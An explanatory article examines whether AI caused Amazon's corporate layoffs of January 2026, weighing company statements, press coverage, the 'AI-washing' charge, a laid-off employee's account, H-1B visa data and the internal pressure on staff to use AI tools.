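# Did AI drive Amazon's January 2026 layoffs? The "AI-washing" accusations and the evidence

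## The January 2026 cuts and what "AI-washing" means

On 28 January 2026, Amazon told its staff that it was cutting about 16,000 corporate jobs, meaning office and technical posts rather than the warehouse and delivery work that most of its employees do. It had announced 14,000 such cuts three months earlier. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had predicted in June 2025 that AI would shrink the corporate workforce over the next few years, and many people saw the layoffs as that prediction coming true. Others suspected "AI-washing", the critics' term for using AI as a flattering cover story for ordinary cost-cutting. Amazon has denied that AI was the main reason for the cuts.

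### The size of the cuts

Amazon's earlier wave of corporate layoffs began in 2022, as the pandemic boom in online shopping faded. The company froze most corporate hiring that year and began cutting about 18,000 workers, according to Fortune (2023). By early 2023 the total had grown to 27,000. The next big round came in October 2025, when Amazon cut 14,000 jobs, followed by the 16,000 in January. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, called the combined 30,000 cuts the largest workforce reduction in Amazon's history. CRN's *Amazon Layoffs* counts 57,000 corporate layoffs across both waves since Jassy took over in 2021.

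The October and January cuts look like two parts of one plan. In the memo that Amazon published on 28 January, its head of human resources, Beth Galetti, wrote that many teams had finished reorganising in October and others only in January. Reuters' *Amazon axes 16,000 jobs as it pushes AI* (2026) also described the January round as completing a plan for around 30,000 cuts. If managers had settled the overall scale by October, nothing that changed only after that, such as a better AI model, can explain it. Galetti added that broad reductions every few months were "not our plan". Amazon has since made smaller cuts. *Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across Kindle, books and HR units* (Betz, 2026) reported the most recent, of fewer than 1,000 jobs, in December.

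Nobody outside Amazon can say exactly what share of its corporate workforce was cut, because the company last gave a public figure in early 2023, when it had around 350,000 corporate employees. On that base, the January cuts come to 4.6% and the two rounds together to 8.6%. Reuters wrote "nearly 10%", as did Hallam (2026) in *Amazon cuts more corporate jobs in post-pandemic downsize*. The true share could well be above 8.6%. It is 9.3% if all 27,000 jobs cut in the earlier wave are subtracted from the 350,000 and there has been no net hiring since. The 30,000 jobs are just under 2% of Amazon's entire workforce of about 1.57 million.

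The 16,000 is also the number of roles Amazon planned to eliminate, and fewer people may have left. Most affected US staff had 90 days to look for another job at the company, and Galetti wrote that Amazon would keep hiring in areas it considered strategic. Amazon did not break the number down by department. Employees who contacted Reuters or posted online said the cuts affected several units of Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, along with the Alexa voice assistant, Prime Video, devices, advertising and last-mile delivery.

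The 16,000 corporate job cuts should not include the jobs lost when Amazon closed stores. On 27 January, the day before the corporate announcement, Amazon said it would close all its Amazon Go convenience stores and Amazon Fresh supermarkets, 72 shops in total according to Axios' *Amazon's physical retail reset and layoffs both reflect efficiency drive* (2026). Axios called the closures unrelated to the corporate cuts, while Reuters described them as the start of those cuts. Amazon declined to tell The Baltimore Banner how many store jobs were going, but the layoff notices that large US employers must file with the state in advance (WARN notices, after the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act) allow a rough estimate. The Banner listed 742 jobs at five Maryland stores, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Amazon to lay off nearly 1,000 Philly-area workers* (2026) covers six more shops.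 Newsweek's reading of the filings, carried in the Miami Herald's *Amazon layoffs hit four states this week*, adds 691 jobs in northern Virginia and 4,865 in California, where most were at Fresh stores. Even if only half of the Californian jobs were in stores, these places alone account for nearly 5,000, so roughly 5,000 is a cautious estimate of the store jobs lost.

### How a word about products came to be used of layoffs

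"AI-washing" is modeled on "greenwashing", the practice of exaggerating how environmentally friendly a product is. The term has been in use since about 2019, but for most of that time it did not refer to jobs. The law firm Winston & Strawn described it as false, misleading or exaggerated claims about what the AI in a company's products and services can do. In the best-known cases, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, charged two investment advisory firms, Delphia and Global Predictions, in March 2024 over what Fortune (2024) reported as false and misleading statements about their use of AI. Both firms settled without admitting or denying the charges.

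In the newer sense, AI-washing means exaggerating AI's part in a decision to cut staff. In mid-January 2026, about two weeks before Amazon's announcement, the market research firm Forrester defined it as "attributing financially motivated cuts to future AI implementation". According to Forrester's *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate*, many companies announcing AI-related layoffs had no mature, vetted AI applications ready to do the work.

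The New York Times took up the term on 31 January, three days after the Amazon memo. PYMNTS's *AI Layoff News Sparks ‘AI Washing’ Worries* summarised the Times article, which discussed Amazon alongside companies such as Pinterest that had openly tied their cuts to AI. In Fortune on 2 February, Rogelberg (2026), in *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it*, opened with the Amazon cuts before discussing the charge of AI-washing. Zillman (2026), in *‘AI-washing’ and ‘forever layoffs’*, published in Fortune on 10 February, concluded that the Amazon cuts did not appear to come directly from automation. Within about two weeks of the announcement, Amazon had become a standard example in articles about AI-washing, whether or not the term fitted its cuts.

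Rogelberg uses "AI-washing" to mean falsely attributing layoffs to AI, while Zillman also includes job cuts made in premature anticipation of savings from AI. But a manager who cuts staff because they sincerely expect AI to take over some work next year may be making a mistake without disguising anything. It seems better to keep bad forecasts separate from false explanations, and to use "AI-washing" only when a company presents AI as the cause of job cuts that something else explains better.

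### Three ways AI can cause a cut, and three other causes

People who argue about whether "AI caused" a layoff often have different mechanisms in mind.

The most familiar explanation is replacement, where a company cuts a job because AI already does the work or lets fewer people do it. Salesforce, a business software company, gave this explanation when it eliminated 4,000 customer support roles in 2025 (Rumage, 2026, *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it 'AI Washing'?*). If the explanation is right, the company should have a working AI tool and be getting about the same work done with fewer people.

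Managers can make anticipatory cuts without a working AI tool if they expect to have one. Such cuts may be far more common than replacing workers with AI already in use. Rumage cites a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 60% said they had reduced headcount in anticipation of efficiencies from AI, while 2% reported large reductions because of AI they had put to use. The two answers are not quite comparable, since only the second specifies large cuts. A company that guesses wrong may have to hire people back, and Forrester predicts that employers will quietly reverse more than half of the layoffs they attribute to AI.

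The third mechanism is cutting jobs to fund AI. The company frees money for data centres, chips or AI specialists, whether or not AI can do the work of the people who leave. Their colleagues may absorb the work, or it may stop. Nickelsburg (2026), in *Amazon lays off 16,000 employees in major reduction of force*, reports that experts see this motive behind the repeated layoffs at Amazon and its rivals. One of them is Andy Challenger of Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that counts announced US job cuts. He told her that tech companies were under a lot of pressure to make cuts because of what they had invested, and that it was "a lot less clear" whether AI was really replacing jobs.

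Nickelsburg also spoke to two senior Amazon employees who felt that managers now expected them to use AI to make up for departed colleagues. In these accounts, the colleagues left before AI was expected to cover their work, which is different from AI replacing them. A team that loses people for any reason will use whatever tools it has, so heavy use of AI after a layoff is weak evidence that AI caused it.

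Overhiring is the cause unrelated to AI that comes up most often in Amazon's case, and the company has acknowledged it. Amazon's total headcount roughly doubled between 2019 and 2024. Matt McClain joined in 2020 to help forecast how many employees Amazon would need, and lost his job in the October round. He told Nickelsburg that the company had hired the people it needed at the time and later needed fewer. Overhiring in this sense means employing more people than later demand could keep busy, so the hiring may have been reasonable at the time.

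Excess management layers are a related complaint, about an organisation's structure more than its size. A company can have the right number of engineers and still have too many managers between them and the person who makes the decisions. Jassy has blamed Amazon's rapid growth for extra layers that slowed its decisions.

General cost pressure is the vaguest of the rival causes. It can lead even successful companies to cut jobs. Chris Martin, a researcher at the jobs site Glassdoor, told Zillman that some companies were doing well and cutting staff to raise profits further. Cost pressure is also the hardest cause to distinguish from the need to fund AI. A company that is spending heavily on data centres while trying to protect its profits has both motives, and the salary savings don't show which one led to the cuts.

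### A team of ten

Suppose a team of ten people at a large company writes sales reports. The company enlarged the team during the pandemic, and sales have since settled at a level that eight people could handle. An AI tool now drafts the routine reports, which saves one person's work. The team's director expects next year's version of the tool to save another person's work, so she cuts four jobs.

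Two of the four jobs were cut because of overhiring, one was a replacement and one was an anticipatory cut, so it is fair to attribute half of the cuts to AI. The director probably chose the four people by performance, salary or location, and none of them can find out whether theirs was one of the "AI" jobs.

It gets worse if head office has also ordered every team to cut its payroll by 40% to help pay for new data centres. (Assume that everyone on the team earns the same.) The director still cuts four jobs, but there are now two sets of sufficient reasons for doing so. One can take them away in turn and see what changes:

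| What the company has | Jobs cut |
|---|---|
| The AI tool, the forecast and the order from head office | 4 |
| The order only | 4 |
| The tool and the forecast only | 4 |
| No AI of any kind, and no data centres to pay for | 2 |

The tool's makers could truthfully say that the team would have lost four people without the tool, and the finance department could truthfully say the same about its order. Yet without AI, two people would have kept their jobs. So the useful question is about AI as a whole: would the company have cut this job at about this time without it? If the order had come from a fall in profits unrelated to AI, the bottom row would show 4, and AI would have made no difference to the number of jobs lost. The team would still look the same from the outside, with the same tool and the same six people left.

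Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, applied more or less this test in February 2026, when he said that some companies were "blaming AI for layoffs that they would otherwise do". *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports the remark, along with his view that AI was really displacing some workers. The test is hard to apply because nobody observes the bottom row, and one can only estimate what Amazon would have done without AI. For companies in general, S&P Global concluded that AI alone could not explain recent headcount reductions and that other factors were in many cases at least as important. That is plausible, but it does not show how much each factor contributed at any one company.

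### Whether Amazon blamed AI at all

A company is only AI-washing if it blamed AI for its cuts, and accounts conflict on whether Amazon did. Reuters wrote that Amazon had cited AI and concerns about its corporate culture as reasons for the October cuts. CRN wrote that Amazon's leaders did not discuss AI's effect on the decisions in either round. A critic quoted in Quartz said Jassy "initially linked Amazon's cuts to AI, then walked it back". The January memo does not mention AI.

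Part of the confusion comes from Jassy's June 2025 prediction that AI would shrink Amazon's workforce. The Business Journal (2026), in an article about N. Lee Plumb, a laid-off employee who had been a heavy user of Amazon's AI coding tool, wrote that many people "assumed" the January cuts reflected Jassy's push for AI. That assumption doesn't show that Amazon itself attributed the cuts to AI, but it was unsurprising given the chief executive's prediction.

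Amazon may instead have understated AI's role in the layoffs. According to PYMNTS, the Times article reported that many analysts believed Amazon was cutting staff to save money for investment in AI, while the company spoke of reducing bureaucracy.

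## What Amazon and other employers said

People who think AI caused the cuts usually start with Jassy's memo of 17 June 2025, which Amazon published the day he sent it to staff. Most of the memo describes the company's AI products. Towards the end, Jassy wrote that Amazon would need fewer people for some work and more for other work. He said the net effect was hard to know, but he expected AI to shrink the total corporate workforce over the next few years by making the company more efficient.

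Jassy forecast a smaller workforce without saying how much smaller. He didn't commit to layoffs, since a company can also shrink by hiring fewer people than leave. He expected AI to replace workers as the efficiency gains arrived. But he also wrote that Amazon was "still at the relative beginning" with AI, and that many of the agents he had in mind (software that carries out tasks on a user's behalf) did not exist yet. It would be surprising if Amazon had built them and given them the work of 14,000 people by late October. The memo is more consistent with cuts made in anticipation of the efficiency gains, because a manager whose chief executive expects a smaller workforce has less reason to defend a marginal job, even if nobody can name the tool that will do the work.

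Jassy's campaign to make Amazon flatter began before this memo. *Andy Jassy's shareholder letter highlights his quest to resurrect the startup* (Del Rey, 2025) describes an order to remove management layers and raise the ratio of workers to managers by 15%. In June, Jassy linked the campaign to AI, writing that he wanted Amazon to operate like the world's largest start-up and that AI would be "a substantial catalyst". He had therefore already tied that culture to AI when Amazon later attributed the layoffs to culture.

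### Two explanations in the October memo

Galetti announced the 14,000 cuts on 28 October 2025 in a memo titled "Staying nimble and continuing to strengthen our organizations", according to The Daily Beast's *Amazon Axes Thousands of Jobs in AI Bloodbath*. Early in the text that Amazon published, she gave her main reasons: the cuts continued the previous year's work on culture by reducing bureaucracy, removing layers and moving resources towards the company's "biggest bets".

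Galetti mentioned AI further down, when explaining why a company that was doing well would cut jobs. She said that the world was changing quickly and AI was letting companies innovate much faster than before, so Amazon was convinced it needed a leaner organisation with fewer layers.

In this account, AI caused the cuts only indirectly. Galetti argued that AI had sped up business and that a company with too many managers could not keep up. She did not write that AI was doing anyone's job, or that it soon would. This mechanism is different from replacement, anticipatory cuts or cutting jobs to fund AI, and it is very hard to test. Jassy had ordered the flattening of management before he linked it to AI in the June memo, so some version of it would probably have gone ahead without AI. At most, AI might explain why Amazon went further or faster.

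Jassy's original flattening order was to raise the ratio of workers to managers by 15%, which means having about 13% fewer managers if every worker stays. Cutting 30,000 jobs this way would require about 230,000 managers among Amazon's roughly 350,000 corporate employees. So either the company went far past the 15% target or many of the people it cut were not managers. Accounts differ on who was cut. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote in *CEO Andy Jassy says Amazon’s 14,000 layoffs weren’t about cutting costs* that the October cuts mostly affected middle managers, while CRN listed applied scientists and software engineers among those laid off.

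The phrase "biggest bets" may matter more than the passage about AI. Fortune (2025) took the bets to include the tens of billions of dollars Amazon was spending each year on data centres and other AI infrastructure. If so, Galetti was describing, in mild language, cuts to fund AI. She did not name the bets, though, and Amazon has other expensive projects, such as a satellite internet network.

Galetti also wrote that in 2026 Amazon expected to find more places to remove layers and "realize efficiency gains", and she referred to Jassy's comments from earlier in the year. Hart, in The Verge's *Amazon is cutting 14,000 corporate jobs*, took this as a reference to the June memo, in which the efficiency gains were to come from AI. If Hart is right, Amazon warned its staff in October that AI would account for some of the next year's cuts. But "efficiency gains" is also ordinary management language,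 so the phrase is weak evidence.

### "Not the reason behind the vast majority"

Amazon issued a partial denial the same day. Kelly Nantel, a spokesperson, told The Verge that AI was "not the reason behind the vast majority of reductions". Hart added her statement to his article and noted that she gave no specifics. Amazon had used almost the same words about the first round of cuts, in January, in an email to the Associated Press, whose report Carrier Management carried in early February 2026. Amazon therefore did not devise the wording in response to the AI-washing accusations that followed the second round.

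Neither statement gives the share of cuts outside the "vast majority." If AI was the reason for 5% of the 16,000 cuts in January, 800 people lost their jobs because of it. At 10%, the figure is 1,600. Across both rounds, the same shares come to 1,500 and 3,000 people. Some people would call 80% a vast majority, which would leave 3,200 for January alone. Any of these would be a large layoff at most companies, so the denial is compatible with AI having replaced many people at Amazon.

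Amazon denied that AI was "the reason" for the layoffs, but a job cut can have several reasons. If Amazon's statement is true, replacement by AI is not the main explanation for the layoffs, but AI could still have contributed to many of them in other ways.

On 30 October, Jassy went further than his spokesperson, telling investors on Amazon's quarterly earnings call that the cuts were "not really financially driven" and "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least". According to the extract in CRN's *Amazon CEO Explains Layoffs, Buying ‘A Lot Of Nvidia,’ AI Chip Innovation* (2025), he put them down to culture. He said years of fast growth had left Amazon with many more people and layers, which could weaken the "ownership" felt by the employees who did the actual work. In an interview reported by Nickelsburg, Jassy also said Amazon was not replacing laid-off workers with AI. He complained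 about meetings to prepare for other meetings, and about employees who no longer brought recommendations because they knew the decision would come three meetings later.

By saying "Not right now, at least," Jassy left open the possibility that AI would shrink the workforce later, consistent with the June forecast. He was speaking about the October round, but if Amazon had already decided the scale of both rounds by then, his denial should also cover most of the January cuts. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that on the same call he said the "technological transformation" under way meant companies had to be nimble, which is close to what Galetti had written two days earlier. Both treated AI as a reason to be lean, but neither described it as a substitute for the people leaving.

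Jassy's claim that money was not really behind the cuts is harder to accept. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Amazon was under intense pressure from investors to tighten its finances, and that its growth in AI lagged behind that of Microsoft and other rivals. Amazon had $17.4 billion of operating income in that quarter, so Jassy may only have meant that the company was not in trouble. But Galetti had told staff that the cuts would shift resources to the company's biggest bets, which is a financial purpose even if the company was not short of cash.

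### Silence in January and a boast in April

Galetti did not mention AI in the memo that Amazon published on 28 January 2026. She kept October's reasons about layers, ownership and bureaucracy, but dropped the "biggest bets" and the explanation of why a successful company was cutting jobs. The closest she came to October's AI passage was a closing remark that the world was "changing faster than ever", which was very similar to the words that had introduced her point about AI in October.

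Galetti presented the January cuts as the rest of the reorganisation she had announced in October, so the reasons for the October cuts presumably still applied, and the omission does not amount to a new denial. Amazon may have left AI out of the January memo because its remarks about AI had dominated the October headlines. PR Daily's *The Scoop* judged that Galetti had clearly written the memo for outside audiences as well as for employees. Nothing Amazon has published confirms that motive.

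Jassy's next annual letter to shareholders came out on 9 April 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy highlights AI growth in annual shareholder letter*, 2026). In the letter, which Amazon published in full, he wrote at length about AI but did not mention the layoffs. He came closest when he wrote that operating like the biggest start-up was "the primary reason" Amazon had worked to flatten its organisation over the past year, a phrase that, like "vast majority", leaves room for other reasons. He was pleased that decisions and delivery had become faster.

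Jassy's letter also gives the most striking example of labour-saving AI in any of these statements. Amazon needed a new engine to run the AI models that its cloud customers use through its Bedrock service. Jassy wrote that such a job might normally take 40 people about a year, but that six very skilled engineers using Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, did it in 76 days. Taken literally, that is about 1.25 person-years of work instead of 40, a 32-fold reduction.

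The figure deserves a lot of skepticism because the 40 people are a hypothetical estimate, the six engineers were unusually good, and Amazon sells Kiro. Jassy picked the case to impress shareholders, and he did not write that anyone lost a job because of it. Still, a company that can do some of its engineering with a small fraction of the usual staff has a real opportunity to replace people. The example makes it easier to believe that AI accounts for some of the job cuts outside Amazon's "vast majority". It doesn't show how many, and Jassy did not date the project, so it may have finished too late to affect the plans for the layoffs.

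### How "Amazon blames AI" reached the headlines

Most reports that Amazon blamed AI go back to the passage in Galetti's memo about the company performing well. ABC News' *Amazon to cut at least 14,000 jobs, blames advancement in AI* (2025) made the claim in its headline and supported it with her description of AI as transformative. PC Gamer wrote that the reason for the cuts was "laid bare" in the same memo. Engadget's *Amazon cuts its workforce by 14,000 in further embrace of AI* said the impetus was "of course" AI.

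These reporters had a point, since Galetti had raised the question of why Amazon was cutting jobs and mentioned AI in her answer. But their reports changed the kind of cause she described. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Amazon will cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in AI push* (2025) attributed the cuts partly to the company's adoption of AI. Galetti had written about what AI was doing for companies in general, and had not claimed that Amazon's own tools had made 14,000 people unnecessary.

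The headlines also conflicted. Two days after the ABC News story, Jassy's remarks on the earnings call led to Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025). Both outlets relied on accurate quotations. CRN's October report was titled *Amazon Confirms 14,000 Layoffs; Says ‘AI’ Innovation Reason For ‘Reducing Roles’*, but in January CRN found it "very interesting" that Amazon was mostly leaving AI out of the discussion. The Daily Beast put "AI bloodbath" in its headline and Amazon's denial in the text of the same article.

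News reports made Jassy's June forecast sound more certain over time. On the day of the memo, Day and Soper (2025), in *Amazon's Jassy says AI will reduce company's corporate ranks*, quoted it with its hedges. By October, The Daily Beast described it as confirmation that AI would "inevitably" lead to terminations. On the morning of the January cuts, FOX 13's *Amazon cuts 16,000 jobs across company in latest round of layoffs* (2026) said that Amazon had stated its intention to replace corporate workers with generative AI. The Associated Press wrote of Jassy's "push to" reduce the workforce and left the words "we expect that this will" off the start of its quotation. The coverage had turned an uncertain forecast about the next few years into a policy, which made the layoffs look like a result of that policy.

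### Pinterest, Dow, Expedia and Home Depot

Several other employers announced cuts in the same weeks, and some mentioned AI much more readily than Amazon did. The Associated Press report in Carrier Management covers four useful comparisons.

| Company | Jobs cut | What the company said about AI | AI's role, if the company is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinterest | Up to 15% of staff | It was moving resources to AI-focused roles and teams | Cuts to fund AI |
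| Dow | 4,500 | A new plan would use AI and automation to raise productivity | Replacement or anticipatory cuts |
| Expedia | 162 technology jobs in Seattle | It gave a message similar to Pinterest's | Unclear |
| Home Depot | 800 | AI and automation did not drive the cuts | None |
| Amazon | 16,000 corporate jobs | AI was not the reason for the "vast majority" | Some, of unknown size |

The Associated Press called Pinterest the most explicit in asserting that AI drove its layoffs. Pinterest was letting people go as part of a shift toward hiring staff who were proficient in AI. It did not claim that AI could do the work of the people it dismissed. If Galetti's "biggest bets" were mainly AI projects, Amazon was doing something similar in October but described it less directly.

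Dow, a chemicals company, came closer to claiming replacement. It tied its 4,500 layoffs to a plan for raising productivity and returns to shareholders. A new plan is mostly about the future, so at least some of those cuts were probably anticipatory. Pinterest and Dow both made their statements in regulatory disclosures, where misleading investors can bring legal trouble. That is a reason to trust the disclosures more than an emailed comment from a press office, but a weak one, because a phrase such as "AI-focused roles" is too vague to prove false.

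Expedia's cuts don't fit its message well. Several of the 162 people it dismissed held AI-specific jobs, including machine-learning scientists. A company that wants to invest more in AI would normally keep them. A travel website could still use more AI with fewer scientists if it switched from building its own models to buying them. But the mismatch shows why it is worth comparing a company's explanation with the jobs it cut.

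Home Depot said its cuts were "truly about speed, agility" and about serving its customers and front-line workers. Amazon had cited "speed and ownership" for its own cuts. Both companies gave nearly the same reason for shrinking their head offices, but only Home Depot ruled out AI completely. An employer can seemingly cite speed whatever the reason for a layoff, so outsiders can learn very little from Amazon's use of it. Peloton, the exercise equipment maker, was blunter in the same week and said it was cutting 11% of its workforce to reduce costs.

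### Reasons to claim AI and reasons to deny it

Employers can benefit from attributing layoffs to AI. N. Lee Plumb, the former Amazon employee who used Kiro heavily, told the Associated Press that a company that was "bloated in the first place" can cut staff, credit AI and have "a value story" for investors. Ernie Tedeschi, a former chief economist of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, told Axios in October that companies were under a lot of pressure to tell investors and boards they were adopting AI. Amazon has a further incentive because it sells AI tools to other businesses, and its own layoffs could help demonstrate what those tools can do.

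Amazon also had obvious reasons to deny AI's role. Jassy had asked employees to experiment with AI whenever they could and find ways to get more done with smaller teams. They will be less willing to do that if they think they are automating away their own jobs. A large employer that says it is replacing staff with software may also attract politicians' attention and displease customers.

Jassy made his forecast about AI and jobs in a memo to employees, and Galetti brought AI into the October announcement in another. But on a call with investors, Jassy said AI was not really the cause of the layoffs. This gives his denial a little more weight, because AI was the flattering explanation, and a company telling each audience what it wanted to hear would have offered it to investors and reassured its staff.

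It should not get much more than that. Amazon publishes its memos, so investors and employees can each read what it tells the other. Jassy also didn't need the layoffs to prove that Amazon was doing well in AI, because he could point to the growth of the cloud business, as he did in the April letter. Amazon's shares rose more than 5% that day, and SiliconANGLE suggested the new AI figures as one possible reason.

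One could read Amazon's statements as a way to let investors draw the hopeful conclusion that AI was behind the cuts, without Amazon having to defend that claim. The company signalled in general terms that AI would let it run with fewer people, but when asked about a particular round of layoffs, it denied that AI was the main reason. This reading fits the events of 2025 fairly well, especially the three days in October when Galetti raised AI, Nantel played it down and Jassy said "not right now".

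But an honest company could have made the same statements. The June forecast was about the next few years and the denials were about cuts already under way, so they don't contradict each other. Galetti's January memo also counts against a deliberate signal. She was announcing the larger of the two rounds, which was a good opportunity to mention AI again, and she didn't. Amazon seems more likely to have spoken loosely in October and then become careful than to have planned the ambiguity.

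The only passage that could support a charge of AI-washing is in the October memo, and Amazon's spokesperson qualified it within hours. The opposite suspicion, that Amazon has played down AI's part in the layoffs, is harder to dismiss. Its denials seem to be about AI doing people's work, and in them Amazon doesn't directly say whether it cut jobs to help pay for AI. Jassy's remark "not really financially driven" comes closest to an answer, but it doesn't fit easily with Galetti's promise to shift resources to the biggest bets.

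## What laid-off and remaining workers reported

Amazon's employees had less reason than its executives to protect the company's image, and many had used the AI tools that were supposedly taking over their work. But most could see only their own team, and few would have known why a particular job was cut. Their accounts are therefore better evidence of how well the tools worked, and how hard managers pushed employees to use them, than of why Amazon laid people off.

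### N. Lee Plumb's account

The best-known account comes from N. Lee Plumb, who lost his job in the January round after eight years at Amazon. He was his team's head of "AI enablement", which presumably meant helping colleagues adopt AI. In an Associated Press report that The Business Journal carried on 2 February 2026, Plumb said he had used Kiro to "solve massive problems" in the company's compensation system, and that Amazon had flagged him as one of its top users. He said only five people in the company used Kiro more than he did "or had achieved more milestones".

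Plumb was sure only that he hadn't lost his job for failing to adopt AI. In his "value story" theory of the layoffs, companies need to show a return on their AI spending. He argued that cutting staff looks like efficiency, which attracts capital and raises the share price. That would give a bloated company a reason to credit AI for its layoffs, but Plumb said only that a company "could potentially" do so. The theory fits Amazon imperfectly, because the company denied that AI was behind most of the cuts.

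The Associated Press gave no second source for Plumb's claims about his Kiro ranking and what he achieved on the compensation system, and Amazon's emailed statement did not address his case. Later reports of a dashboard, badges and a leaderboard for Kiro use make the ranking more believable, since an employee could plausibly have known where he stood. His "milestones" may have been these badges.

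Other outlets exaggerated the story. IBTimes UK's *Employees Speak Out* and The American Bazaar both called Plumb the head of AI enablement for all of Amazon, but the Associated Press described him as holding that role only for his team. *Employees Speak Out* also listed him among Amazon's top five Kiro users, although five people ranked ahead of him, making him sixth at best. It attributed its claims to "employees" in general but named only Plumb. These articles all relied on him, but someone who read several of them could easily think that many insiders had denied AI's role.

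### Whether his layoff counts against AI as the cause

IBTimes UK drew a stronger conclusion than Plumb did, writing that he "should have been safe" if AI were replacing workers. That follows only if Amazon chose whom to lay off by their skill with AI. Managers often cut a whole team or type of job instead. Fortune (2025) reported in October that Amazon was preparing to cut as much as 15% of its human resources staff, with layoffs likely in other divisions too. A manager meeting such a target may lose enthusiastic AI users too.

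Skill with AI could make someone easier to cut. An employee who automates much of the work on a compensation system leaves less of it to do, and colleagues who have learned to use AI need less help from the person who taught them. There is no evidence that either happened to Plumb. But one would expect occasional layoffs like his whether or not AI was replacing people.

Kiro may also have saved work for someone other than Plumb. In a 2025 candidate survey on Ballotpedia's *Nicholas Plumb* page, he described a career in operations at Walmart and Amazon, including opening warehouses, and did not mention programming. If someone with that background could use Kiro to fix serious problems in a software system, Amazon may have needed less of a software engineer's time. Plumb's account is usually cited as evidence against AI as the cause of the layoffs, but it is also some of the stronger evidence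 that Kiro was useful before January.

The layoff of one of Amazon's top six Kiro users is weak evidence about whether using Kiro protected workers. The January round cut about 4.6% of corporate jobs, based on Amazon's last public headcount. If everyone faced that risk regardless of Kiro use, there was about a 25% chance that at least one of the six would lose their job. If heavy use halved the risk, the chance was still 13%. By this rough calculation, a layoff among the six is only about twice as likely if Kiro use gave no protection as it is if heavy use halved the risk.

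Even that is too generous, because reporters would presumably have been interested in any laid-off star user. If anyone in the top 100 would have made a good story, the two chances rise to 99% and 90%, and finding one such person is almost no evidence either way. (This assumes that each person's risk was independent, which is wrong if Amazon cut whole teams, but the basic point survives.) The calculation is also only about whether using AI protected people, not whether AI caused the 16,000 cuts.

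Jassy assured employees in June 2025 that those who embraced AI would be well placed. Plumb's case shows that this was not guaranteed. Testing whether it was true on average would require layoff rates for heavy and light AI users in similar jobs, which Amazon has not published.

### Plumb's other explanation: work visas

When he lost his job, Plumb was already running for Congress in Texas, on a platform of stopping the technology industry from using work visas to "replace American workers with cheaper foreign labor". On a podcast that The American Bazaar summarised, he said that his team at Amazon went from 95% American to having him as its only American within five or six years. He called this anecdotal, and proposed a two-year pause on some employment visas. He had complained about "foreign labor programs" in the 2025 survey, so he held these views before the layoff, but they were also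 politically useful to him. He came last of four candidates in the Republican primary on 3 March 2026, with 1,106 votes, or 1.7%.

The main visa in question, the H-1B, lets employers bring in foreign workers for skilled jobs. The law limits companies to a combined 85,000 new H-1Bs a year, and Amazon receives more than any other employer. The National Foundation for American Policy's *H-1B Petitions and Denial Rates in FY 2025* (2025) gives the number of petitions the government approved for new employment at Amazon. The foundation favours more visas, but its counts come from government data. The US fiscal year begins on 1 October of the previous calendar year.

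| Fiscal year | Amazon's approved petitions for new H-1B employment |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 6,396 |
| 2023 | 4,052 |
| 2024 | 3,871 |
| 2025 | 4,644 |

These figures support part of Plumb's complaint. Amazon kept recruiting visa workers while laying people off, and its new approvals rose 20% in the last full year before the big cuts. More than 60% of its certified applications for new H-1B jobs that year were for software developers, according to the National Foundation for American Policy's *AI and H-1B Visas* (2026). Amazon was also laying off software engineers, so some Americans may well have lost jobs that visa holders could do.

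However, replacing an American with a visa holder leaves the number of employees unchanged, and Amazon was eliminating 30,000 roles. Visas might help explain who left a particular team, but they can't explain why the whole corporate workforce shrank, unless Amazon later refilled the same jobs.

There were also too few new H-1B workers to explain the layoffs. Even if each one approved in fiscal 2025 had displaced an American at Amazon, they would account for only about 15% of the 30,000 jobs. Approvals over the four years total about 19,000, a third of the 57,000 corporate layoffs since 2021. The true share is probably far lower, because some new workers filled jobs that Amazon was adding, and others may already have been working there on student visas as recent graduates. The count leaves out other work visas and jobs that moved abroad, though.

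In a September 2025 letter to Jassy, Senators Grassley and Durbin (2025) wrote that Amazon had received approval that year "to hire at least 10,044 H-1B employees". That is more than twice the foundation's count of new approvals, so it must include renewals or other petitions for people who already held the visa. The senators also asked whether Amazon had displaced any American employees with H-1B workers. The public data can't show whether it did, because it doesn't match visas to the jobs that Amazon cut.

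It also can't show whether the visa workers were cheaper. The foundation points out that the median H-1B salary in computer-related jobs was $125,000 in fiscal 2024. That is high by national standards, but the figure covers all employers, and the relevant comparison is between what Amazon pays visa workers and Americans for the same job. The senators also asked Jassy for that comparison.

Amazon's demand for visas seems to have fallen as the layoffs began. The American Bazaar (2026) reported that the company's certified applications, an early step in hiring an H-1B worker, fell 34%, from 4,647 in the last three months of 2024 to 3,057 in the same months of 2025. That period covers the October layoffs and the run-up to January's. If Amazon had been replacing Americans with visa holders, one would expect applications to rise. But the government had also introduced a $100,000 fee for many new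 H-1B workers coming from abroad, which would have reduced applications whatever Amazon planned.

*Tech Firms Brace for Next Phase of H-1B Changes* (Suryamurthy, 2026) reported in July that Amazon had 4,831 approved petitions so far in fiscal 2026. The Indian firm Infosys had 3,195 in the same data, although it had not made the top 25 for new approvals the year before, when 303 was enough. The 2026 totals therefore seem to include renewals, of which Amazon has many thousands each year, so its figure probably doesn't show a rebound.

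### How Amazon pushed its staff to use AI

Plumb also described pressure to use the tools. He told the Associated Press that if employees weren't using them, "your manager would get a report" and would talk to them about it. Amazon has since acknowledged, in a memo to its software engineers published as *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), that it had in some cases tracked the adoption of AI tools and the use of tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. It used these figures as proxies because the results that mattered were slow to appear and hard to measure.

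A leaderboard called KiroRank also scored employees by their activity on Kiro. By spring 2026, some were doing pointless work to raise their scores, a habit known as "tokenmaxxing". Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026) reported on 12 May that workers were automating non-essential tasks. Amazon shut KiroRank down later that month. According to HRD's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'*, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told employees that its creators had "good intentions". He also asked employees not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI".

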